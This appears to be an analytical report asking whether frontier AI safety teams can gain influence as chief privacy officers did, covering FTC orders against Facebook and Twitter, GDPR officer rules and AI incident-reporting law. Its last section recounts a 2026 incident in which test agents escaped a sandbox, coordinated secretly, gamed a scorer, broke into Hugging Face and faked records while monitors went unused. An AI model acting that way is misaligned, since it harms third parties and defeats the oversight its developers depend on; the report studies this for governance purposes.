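# Where the chief privacy officer analogy breaks down for frontier AI safety teams

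## Chief privacy officers, AI safety teams and the comparison between them

A chief privacy officer is the senior employee responsible for how a company collects, uses and shares personal data about customers and staff. Government Technology's *Rise of the Chief Privacy Officer* traces the job to 1999, when the internet advertising firm AllAdvantage gave the title to a privacy lawyer, Ray Everett-Church, and to November 2000, when IBM appointed Harriet Pearson and the post took hold among large American corporations. In some companies, these officers later gained access to the board, the power to direct staff across the business and a say in products that engineers were still designing.

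Safety teams at frontier developers are newer than chief privacy officers, and their standing is less settled. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety teams study, test for or reduce severe risks from those models. Like privacy staff, they do work that brings in little money directly and can delay work that does. Whether they can gain influence the way privacy officers did depends on how privacy officers gained it. The best evidence on that comes from Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley's School of Information.

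### Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews

Bamberger and Mulligan were puzzled by how much corporate privacy management had grown since a 1994 study by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith. Smith looked at seven American companies and found that middle managers with no expertise in privacy were responsible for it. Top executives rarely asked about it, and companies ignored what policies they had. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law and recommended something closer to the European model, with uniform principles and a government board. Congress passed no such general law. Yet by 2012, as Bamberger and Mulligan recount in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), large companies had created chief privacy officers, law firms had built privacy practices, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the main professional body in the field, had over 12,000 members.

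For their first American study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* mentions officers at nine companies, which probably refers to this round. Bamberger and Mulligan then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In each country they asked people who knew the field, including academics, lawyers, advocates, regulators and journalists, which privacy officers others looked to for good practice. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2012, mostly in person, and lasted 90 to 135 minutes. The researchers also spoke to regulators, outside lawyers, and managers and engineers at the same firms, and read organisation charts and internal process documents. They reported "over sixty" interviews in the 2013 article and more than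 100 for their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*. The companies came from many industries, but most were large.

The strongest privacy officers were in the United States and Germany. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* (2013), called this startling, because debates about privacy law usually treat Germany as strict and the United States as lax. In both countries the leading officers held senior positions and had specialists throughout the company's business units. One American officer had twenty people working only on privacy and directed 300 more in other departments. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, the two described French privacy leads as lower-level players, because the regulator had traditionally decided what privacy meant. Spanish privacy leads worked on compliance and government relations and had little contact with the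 business units, and British ones came from lower levels of management. All four European countries were then under the same 1995 EU directive, so the shared legal framework cannot explain the differences among them.

### How privacy officers gained influence

The interviewees attribute it to a chain of causes that starts with a vague legal duty. The main American privacy enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a consumer-protection agency that relies mainly on a statute against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which doesn't list forbidden uses of data. From 1995 the agency worked out how the statute applied to privacy through workshops, reports, negotiations with industry and individual cases. It came to consider what consumers expected, and it pursued some practices that companies had disclosed in their notices, so a company could follow every specific rule and still face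 enforcement.

Vagueness worries executives only if somebody can punish them for guessing wrong. The FTC became a credible enforcer, meaning an outside body whose power to punish a company is real enough to change what its executives decide. It could investigate a firm, publicise the case and settle it with a consent order, which binds the company to specific duties for years. Advocacy groups could make use of this power by sending the FTC complaints. Summarising the research in *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) notes that some of the officers in the study owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers.

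Forty-five states then passed laws requiring companies to disclose security breaches to the people affected. Bamberger and Mulligan write that these laws turned "previously unnoticeable corporate lapses into press events", which brought privacy to the board's attention. Privacy officers made use of the publicity. One in France sent the company's "big bosses" a monthly press review of scandals and rulings around the world, and some of them had begun to take an interest.

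Executives at this point saw a danger but could not tell how serious it was, and they needed somebody to interpret it. One American privacy officer recalled being told, in effect, to build "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". The officers spent about half their time outside the company, with officials, advocates and their counterparts at other firms, and formed a view of what would soon be unacceptable. Bamberger and Mulligan connect this to older research on organisations, which found that people who control something a firm needs from outside, such as legal legitimacy, tend to gain power inside it.

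That deference helped privacy officers get staff, the board's attention and a role in product design. They added privacy to the systems that companies already used to track risks and run audits. They trained people in the business units to spot problems early, and some firms made managers take new products through privacy checkpoints. Senior executives in each unit, not the privacy office, were accountable for compliance. One officer said the office's job was to enable the business to comply, and that the response to bad news from a unit was to send in the auditors.

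No single link in this chain seems to be enough. The companies Smith described in 1994 also faced vague law, but nobody enforced it, and they did as little as they could. Spain's regulator punished companies very publicly, but largely over formal requirements, and Spanish privacy officers became specialists in those. Germany had long required firms to appoint a data protection officer with guaranteed independence and access to management, but the German officers said the job had reached its full strength only in recent years, after higher fines, breach laws and the bad publicity that both could bring. They also had allies that American officers lacked, since German law gives workers a council within the firm and representatives on its board, and both took an interest in employee data.

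France comes closer to allowing a comparison of before and after enforcement increased. Its regulator, the CNIL, increased its surprise inspections by half in 2012 and had begun to publicise its sanctions. Several French interviewees called its 2010 public ruling against Acadomia, a private tutoring firm, a turning point. One raised the risk to their company's reputation with the chief executive and got money for automatic audits. These are recollections, and other things were changing in France at the time, including the regulator's leadership, but they are consistent with the German accounts.

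Influence of this kind also reduces independence. Mulligan and Bamberger interviewed privacy officers in American federal agencies for a related study, and in *The Modern Privacy Function* (2013) they report a tension between arguing about strategy at the top and getting privacy into daily work, which requires the trust of the people building things. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one official told them. They concluded that a law requiring firms to have a chief privacy officer was unlikely, on its own, to produce the model they admired.

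### How far to trust the findings

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom the field regarded as its leaders, and asked them about their own jobs. An officer with no influence was unlikely to be chosen, and those who were chosen had little reason to understate their influence. The researchers acknowledge much of this. They say they did not seek results that would hold for companies in general or try to measure how well any firm protected privacy. The documents and the conversations with engineers provide some check on the officers' accounts, but the firms were still the ones with the best reputations.

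In 2016 and 2017 Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers, programmers and designers about how they made products, along with lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Waldman's 2018 article draws on interviews with forty of these people. Few of the engineers remembered meeting a lawyer or privacy specialist one-on-one about their work, and many took privacy to mean encryption or giving users notice. This sample is no more representative than the first, and the two sets of findings are compatible, because a privacy officer can have influence with the board and still be unknown to the people writing the code. But Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at getting privacy into design, which supports the part of the mechanism that depends on an enforcer.

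Another objection is that such offices produce paperwork instead of protection. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that toothless trainings, audits and paper trails now pass for compliance with the law. In a later interview on Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy, Waldman added that privacy professionals discussed impact assessments as a way to spot risks to the company, though the assessments were meant to spot risks to consumers. Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer, disagreed in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), calling it "a false conclusion" to say the assessments are not working.

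Chief privacy officers' influence has not proved permanent either. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reports that top-level posts devoted only to privacy are dwindling, that pay has stagnated and that Google, among others, no longer has the traditional role. *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025), from the executive recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, likewise finds some organisations scaling back their privacy functions. Bloomberg Law links the change to companies' growing maturity in privacy compliance. This roughly fits the mechanism, since a company has less need for someone to interpret privacy requirements once its staff understand them, although the rush of money and attention towards AI is probably also a factor.

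### What safety teams do

A safety team's work has four parts, which one group or several may carry out. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Staff check, for instance, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or conduct AI research with little supervision, and whether it deceives its users or behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Alignment researchers study how to train a model to do what its developers intend, and how to find out whether the training worked. Some of them examine the computations inside the model that produce an answer, because the answer alone can be misleading.

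Safeguards are the protections around a model in use: filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor AI agents, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. In a release review before launch, staff gather the evidence and compare the test results with the safety framework, a published document that lists which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. An executive who also has commercial duties then usually decides whether to release the model, delay it or add protections first.

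The release review is the part of an AI safety team's work that a privacy officer would recognise, because the dispute is about whether a product meets a written standard by a deadline. Much of the rest is closer to laboratory science. Some of the team's work now has legal backing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, describes rules in California and the EU on model evaluation, incident reporting, risk management and whistleblower protection.

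### Who has made the comparison

People in the privacy profession have drawn lessons for AI, but mostly for chief AI officers rather than safety teams. Jules Polonetsky, who was chief privacy officer at the advertising firm DoubleClick and then at AOL in the early 2000s, told Axios that the role offers a playbook for chief AI officers in government. He warned that without tools, staff and authority such posts "can just be for show". The Ethical Tech Project's *Why Privacy Professionals Are Top Candidates for AI Leadership Roles* suggests that privacy staff may be the best people to fill chief AI officer posts. But these officers oversee how an organisation uses AI, much of it made by others, while a safety team at a frontier developer has to consider the harm its own company's next model could do to people outside the company.

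*Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*, an opinion article from the privacy officers' association IAPP, argues that privacy staff already know how to coordinate engineers, security teams and auditors, and need no "technical heroism" of their own as long as someone accountable supplies the answers. That is fair for a bank that buys a chatbot, but at a frontier developer often nobody has the answer yet, however well the departments cooperate.

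*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) draws the most sceptical parallel, treating both privacy technologies and AI alignment techniques as ways for companies to influence the law. If the paper is right, a company's in-house expertise can help to hold off the regulator that gave privacy officers their leverage.

No one appears to have argued at length that safety teams at frontier developers could gain influence the way privacy officers did. The idea is an inference from the privacy research, and its strength depends on how closely the conditions safety teams face resemble those that privacy officers enjoyed. This report uses six questions to compare the two sets of conditions.

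1. Can outsiders see failures? Breach laws made privacy lapses public whether companies liked it or not. Some AI failures are just as plain. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes, OpenAI told both the public and European regulators. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability, however, leaves no victim to notify.

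2. Can the officer measure the risk? A privacy officer can list the systems that hold personal data and check who has access to them. A safety team can report how a model behaved in tests, which is weaker evidence of how it will behave in millions of conversations or when it has some reason to hide what it can do.

3. Can the company survive a failure and learn from it? In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Public condemnation and a congressional hearing followed. Yahoo then strengthened its privacy staff and some years later fought American surveillance demands in a secret court, a change that Bamberger and Mulligan, talking to Solove, credit to the new staff and structures. Shi Tao paid for that lesson, but the company was still there to learn it. The worst outcomes that safety teams work to prevent might leave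 no second attempt.

4. Does caution lose ground to rivals? Privacy officers swapped methods freely across companies, and one told the researchers that this was because protecting data was worth more to an industry as a whole than to any single firm in it. A frontier developer that holds back a model for further testing may hand customers to a competitor that does not.

5. Does the officer apply rules or do research? Privacy officers drew their authority from translating outside expectations into company policy. Safety staff often have to discover what the policy ought to be, and a company can move researchers between teams, or break the teams up, as OpenAI has done more than once, without dropping any rule it has agreed to follow.

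6. Is there a credible enforcer? American privacy officers had the FTC behind them, and German ones gained most of their strength when fines rose. Frontier developers now have legal duties in California and the EU. What matters for a safety team is whether executives expect anyone to punish a breach, and whether the penalty would be large enough to affect a launch.

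## Facebook's 2019 privacy order and Twitter's 2022 resignations

The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied drew much of their influence from executives' fear of the FTC, but the agency mostly let companies decide how to organise the job. In 2019 it used a consent order to specify who could appoint and remove Facebook's privacy officers. Three years later, the privacy, security and compliance chiefs at Twitter, which was also under an FTC order, resigned within two weeks of the company changing owners.

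### What Facebook agreed to

Facebook first accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012. In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the FTC investigated whether Facebook had broken the 2012 order. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) ended the case. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid $5 billion, roughly 9% of its 2018 revenue, and took on duties that last twenty years.

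The most unusual of these duties concern the board. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee made up only of independent directors, who cannot be executives or employees or have other ties that would interfere with their judgement. A separate independent nominating committee decides who qualifies, and the board can appoint or remove privacy committee members only if the nominating committee recommends it.

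Facebook also had to amend its certificate of incorporation so that shareholders now need two-thirds of the votes to remove a privacy committee member for doing that job in good faith, even if they give another reason as a pretext. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled a little under 60% of the votes at the time, enough to decide ordinary matters but not such a removal. (The FTC's press release describes the threshold as a supermajority of the board, but the order refers to shareholders.) The rule covers only removal, so a controlling shareholder could still decline to re-elect a committee member, although the board could then propose only a replacement whom the nominating committee had recommended.

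The privacy committee in turn protects the people who run the privacy programme. Facebook must designate one or more compliance officers, including its "Chief Privacy Officer for Product". The committee must approve the choice, and Facebook can remove an officer from the post only if a majority of the committee votes for it. Zuckerberg therefore can't remove the privacy chief from that role on his own.

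According to the press release, the committee removes Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. It does so for appointments, but the officers have no express veto over products. Facebook must review the privacy of each new or modified product before launch and record whether it was approved, approved with conditions or rejected, but the order does not specify who decides. The order also does not protect an officer's budget, staff or pay, so managers could weaken an officer they could not remove. An outside assessor, not the privacy officer, is guaranteed a private meeting with the committee every quarter. The privacy officer's quarterly report goes to the chief executive and the assessor.

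The officers instead get a written record that several outsiders can read. For any product that poses a material privacy risk, staff must list the safeguards they knew about but did not adopt, and explain why. The FTC can request these reports, and it must approve the assessor who reviews the whole programme every two years. The assessor may not rely mainly on management's word. Facebook must also tell the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, and FTC staff may interview any employee who agrees to talk. A privacy officer can still lose an argument over a launch, but the manager who made the decision knows that a regulator may later read the reasons.

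Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies in all material respects, and that Facebook knows of no material breach that it has neither corrected nor disclosed. They must make the same certification for the whole order once a year. The certifications are less personal than they sound, because each person signs on the company's behalf and may rely on summaries and on certificates from subordinates. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so signing carries some risk, but an executive whose subordinates are wrong or evasive can still sign in good faith.

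Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. According to Hunton, they considered the fine and the remedies too weak for a repeat offender and objected that no individual was liable. Chopra called the treatment of Facebook's officers and directors "a gift of immunity".

In 2023 the FTC proposed a tougher order, alleging that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the 2019 order too. It alleged, among other things, that some apps kept receiving a user's data after 90 days without use, although the company had promised to cut them off. The fault dated from April 2018, before the protected officers existed, so it is weak evidence of how well they did their jobs, though the FTC alleged that it continued after the order took effect. Meta has contested the agency's power to change the terms. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight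 Of FTC Settlement* reports that its lawyer argued that only the federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement.

### Twitter's two weeks

Twitter accepted its first FTC order in 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. In May 2022 the agency accused it of breaking that order by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. Twitter paid $150 million and agreed to a modified order running to 2042, which the commissioners approved 4-0, according to the California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026).

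In one respect, Twitter's order gave insiders more authority than Facebook's did. According to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), only a small group of designated officers could make decisions about collecting, using or disclosing user information. But Twitter had no counterpart to Facebook's protected board committee. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022, the old board dissolved, and Musk became the sole director. Even a rule like Facebook's would have been hard to apply, because no independent directors remained to vote on removing anyone.

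Twitter began laying off half its workforce on 3 November. Gallagher and Wagner (2022), in *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations*, report that the company cut a six-person security team that monitored how advertisers and researchers used their access to user data. The team existed partly to keep Twitter in compliance with the FTC. At least a dozen other people working on security, privacy and compliance also lost their jobs.

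At the same time, Twitter was rushing out a new version of Twitter Blue, a subscription that let people buy the badge that had marked verified accounts. Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, later told FTC lawyers that the new version launched without the usual privacy and security review. Kieran resigned on 9 or 10 November, as did chief information security officer Lea Kissner and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty. X Corp.'s filing and Bloomberg Law's *Twitter’s Top Cyber, Privacy Officials Resign From Company* (2022) differ slightly on who left on which day. The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022) notes that they quit the day before a compliance report to the FTC was due.

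A lawyer on the privacy team then warned colleagues that the legal department planned to have engineers certify their own work's compliance with FTC requirements. The lawyer expected managers to pressure engineers into releasing changes that would cause "major incidents", and also alleged that Musk was not afraid of the FTC. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told staff that they would not go to jail if Twitter broke the order. "It is the company's liability," Spiro wrote. The FTC expressed "deep concern" and said that no chief executive was above the law.

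Twitter that week had nearly everything that had made privacy officers influential elsewhere, including a recent fine, a binding order, close attention from a regulator and heavy press coverage. Twitter Blue still did not get a proper review. If the lawyer was right about Musk, the one executive who mattered was not worried. The resignations did have an effect, since they made news and the FTC issued a warning within hours, but a privacy chief can use that form of pressure only once.

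### The staff who stayed

The order still applied after the chiefs had left. In December 2022 Musk invited a group of outside writers to examine Twitter's internal communications, a project known as the Twitter Files, and told staff to give them "full access to everything". Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024) names two of the security staff who resisted, Andrew Sayler and Seth Wilson. They refused to give one of the writers, Bari Weiss, direct access to the company's systems. Instead, employees looked things up for the writers, so that the writers could work without accessing user data themselves.

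In a February 2024 letter to House Republicans, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, concluded that Musk had directed staff to do things that would have violated the order. She credited "longtime information security employees" who had "implemented safeguards to mitigate the risks". The FTC had found no evidence that Twitter broke the order, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal.

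The FTC order probably helped protect users after the privacy office collapsed, but this episode does not prove that an FTC order can do this. The order gave engineers a legal reason to refuse their employer, whether or not Musk shared their views about privacy. They also had reason to worry about their own legal risk, whatever Spiro had told them, because that autumn a jury had convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in a case about concealing a hack while Uber was dealing with the FTC.

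But the evidence is weaker than Khan's letter suggests. The FTC was defending its investigation against Republicans who called it harassment, so it had an interest in showing that the order mattered. In the published excerpts, Sayler objected to a "disregard for the overall sensitivity and security" of the systems, but a careful security engineer might say the same at a company under no order. The refusal also did Musk little harm, because the writers still got their stories.

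Twitter Blue is a better test than the Twitter Files because the same company was under the same order, and reviewing the product properly would have meant delaying it. The staff lost that dispute. Sayler testified that Musk ignored the security team's warning that paid verification would lead to impersonation, which it soon did. Sayler left the company that December. An AI safety team's request to delay a new model looks much more like the Twitter Blue case than the Twitter Files, because the company's business depends on launching models.

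The order's slower effects may be more impressive. X Corp., formerly Twitter, says it has answered more than 200 FTC demand letters and produced over 22,000 documents since the takeover. It also says that a new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. These claims come from the partly redacted public version of a filing in which X asks the FTC to end the order. Still, the filing describes a company that emptied its privacy office and then had to rebuild one under a regulator's supervision. X argues that it would keep the programme without the order, because privacy laws in Europe, California and elsewhere require much of the same work.

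### The European alternative

Facebook's privacy officers gained protection because the company had got into serious trouble. In the European Union, a data protection officer is protected from the first day, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires such an officer at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale.

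Article 38 requires the employer to involve the officer early in anything to do with personal data and to supply the resources and access the job needs. The employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the officer's powers are limited to advising, monitoring compliance and dealing with the regulator, and the company can ignore the advice and take the consequences.

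The ban on dismissal also has a gap, because an employer can remove a troublesome officer and give another reason, such as a reorganisation. Germany closes much of this gap by allowing companies to dismiss a compulsory data protection officer only for "just cause", a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract without notice. The EU Court of Justice reviewed this rule in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German engineering group, had dismissed its data protection officer in 2018 after deciding to outsource its legal and data protection work, and German courts held that a restructuring was not just cause. The EU court ruled that member states may give officers this extra protection, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with their work, as long as it does not defeat the purpose of the GDPR. A country could not, for instance, make it impossible to remove an incompetent officer.

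*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned the opposite risk, that an officer's other duties compromise the role. The chip manufacturer X-FAB had removed a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, which represents employees in a German company. The court again accepted the German just-cause rule, but it held that a conflict of interests may exist when an officer's other duties involve deciding why and how personal data is processed. It left the German courts to decide whether this officer had such a conflict, and in June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld the removal.

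The two rulings fit awkwardly with the American model. Many of the officers Bamberger and Mulligan admired helped shape products and strategy, and an officer who does enough of that may no longer be independent in the GDPR's sense. German law would have given some protection to a data protection officer dismissed in layoffs like Twitter's, since a reorganisation is roughly the justification that failed in *Leistritz*. It would not have protected the six-person security team, because it covers only the officer and not the people the officer depends on. Dismissal rules also don't help when an officer chooses to resign.

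### Whether the model still works for privacy

Bloomberg Law reported in 2025 that privacy-only posts are declining, that some have become hybrids with AI duties, and that employers increasingly want privacy leaders willing to take on more risk as the business experiments. The last trend is the worrying one because it favours candidates who are less likely to object. But this is trade reporting on hiring trends rather than a count of posts, and a company may well keep a capable privacy staff under an executive with a broader title. Meta has less freedom than most companies to change the role, because its order requires a chief privacy officer for product until about 2040.

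The FTC, which enforces the order, has changed more. Congress gave it five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Slaughter, who had dissented from the Facebook settlement, and another Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letters gave the reason that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" (quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three. Presidents may now remove FTC commissioners at will, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the agency "must therefore be controlled by the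 Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

So the commissioners keep their fixed terms on paper, but no longer have legal protection if they bring a case the president dislikes. Existing orders remain binding, but the Commission can reopen them, and it has shown some willingness to undo its predecessors' work. In an antitrust case, the FTC voted 3-0 to set aside an order that restricted an oil executive's employment at Exxon.

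In 2023, X asked a federal judge to end the FTC's order against Twitter, and lost. On 15 May 2026 it petitioned the Commission itself, which by then was down to two members, according to the petition's cover page. X argued that the Twitter that signed the order no longer exists, that compliance has cost close to $17 million, and that the order diverts engineers from AI work that the president wants to promote. It also accused the previous Commission of using the order to interrogate the company about journalists, and cited testimony from its former assessor at Ernst & Young, who felt that FTC staff had tried to influence the assessment before it began.

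The FTC (2026) invited public comment on the petition. Privacy groups opposed it and twelve states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that X's reasoning would let any company escape an order by changing its name. Swift (2026), in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, predicts that a win for X would lead other large technology companies to ask for the same. X insists its case need not affect Meta's.

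A president who cared about privacy could now push the FTC harder than before, so presidential control need not mean weak enforcement. Formal independence never kept the agency out of politics either, as X's complaints about the Khan years illustrate. But a twenty-year order spans five presidential terms, and an executive can now reasonably wonder whether good relations with the White House would be cheaper than compliance. The American version of the model therefore still works where a company has reason to fear this FTC, the next one, or a state or foreign regulator, but is weaker otherwise. The European version is less exposed to politics because the officer's position rests on a statute that no president or commission can waive, but it guarantees only that the officer can give unwelcome advice and keep the job.

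## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: visible failures and catastrophic stakes

Breach laws gave privacy officers much of their influence by putting companies' failures in the news. The best-documented failure at a frontier developer so far became public in another way. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and work through long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

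Most of the detail comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did and how the company responded. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not cover how OpenAI's staff handled the incident, so OpenAI is almost the only source on what its employees noticed and decided.

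### From a note in May to an attack in July

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in the internal repository from which it and many other agents could install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents, working on separate tasks, began to find such notes and write their own.

On 26 May, agents used the repository to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the company did not understand what the messages meant.

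A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the repository. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use security flaws, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off so that the score reflects the model's full ability. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

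The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the repository offline late on 4 July. This time responders discovered that somebody had administrator control. OpenAI took the repository down, rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that a message board existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

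By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it up to 13 July. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit turned out to be unusable, so they tried to fool the automated scorer instead. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for information about how it worked. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find it, and about 700 agents joined the attack on it. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to beat.

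Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers in a version with more safeguards, did the rest.

### How OpenAI found out

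Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and on 16 July it disclosed that it had been attacked "by an autonomous AI agent". It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

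On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. By then, agents had moved into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

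OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, but 70 days after the first note. Someone at the company had seen part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that recognising such behaviour can take specialists in alignment and safety as well as security. Privacy officers filled this interpreting role. OpenAI seems to have had the specialists but no reliable way to get the alerts to them.

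OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI argues in its report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, its protections were weaker for a highly capable model that nobody outside the company could see than for those products.

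Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR found faked records of the agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the faking it saw was small in scale. Congressman Casar (2026) pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that no agent had alerted a human. Human hackers may cover their tracks too, but most privacy offices deal mainly with careless data practices, which involve no such concealment.

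METR's numbers are approximate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could redact anything that was not already public. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. It says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the report notes any redactions that mattered to those conclusions.

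### What the law makes visible

California's breach-notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in July 2003. It requires a business to tell California residents when an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted data about them, even if no one has misused it. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to identity thieves, at first notified only Californians, because no other state required it to tell anyone. After an outcry it notified people elsewhere, and other states soon passed breach-notification laws. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell the regulator within 72 hours about any breach likely to put people's rights at risk.

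California's nearest equivalent for AI is SB 53, a 2025 law that imposes other duties and fines on frontier developers as well. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

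The definition of such an incident is much narrower than that of a privacy breach. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only case that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

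Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents faked some records, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deceit. But OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that small-scale faking, meant to fool a test scorer, does not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

Even when SB 53 clearly requires a report, it may not become news. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state is to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Breach notices, by contrast, go directly to the people affected.

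The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It too defines an incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen passwords and source code do not clearly qualify, and an escape that the developer stops in time does not qualify at all. A code of practice under the Act partly fills this gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but signing it is voluntary. According to LawAI, OpenAI told European regulators about the attack, though the Act's definition may not have required it to.

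All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If the alert of 27 June had been a reportable incident in California, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But the responders did not think the alert was serious enough to stop a test, so they would probably not have considered reporting it to the Office of Emergency Services.

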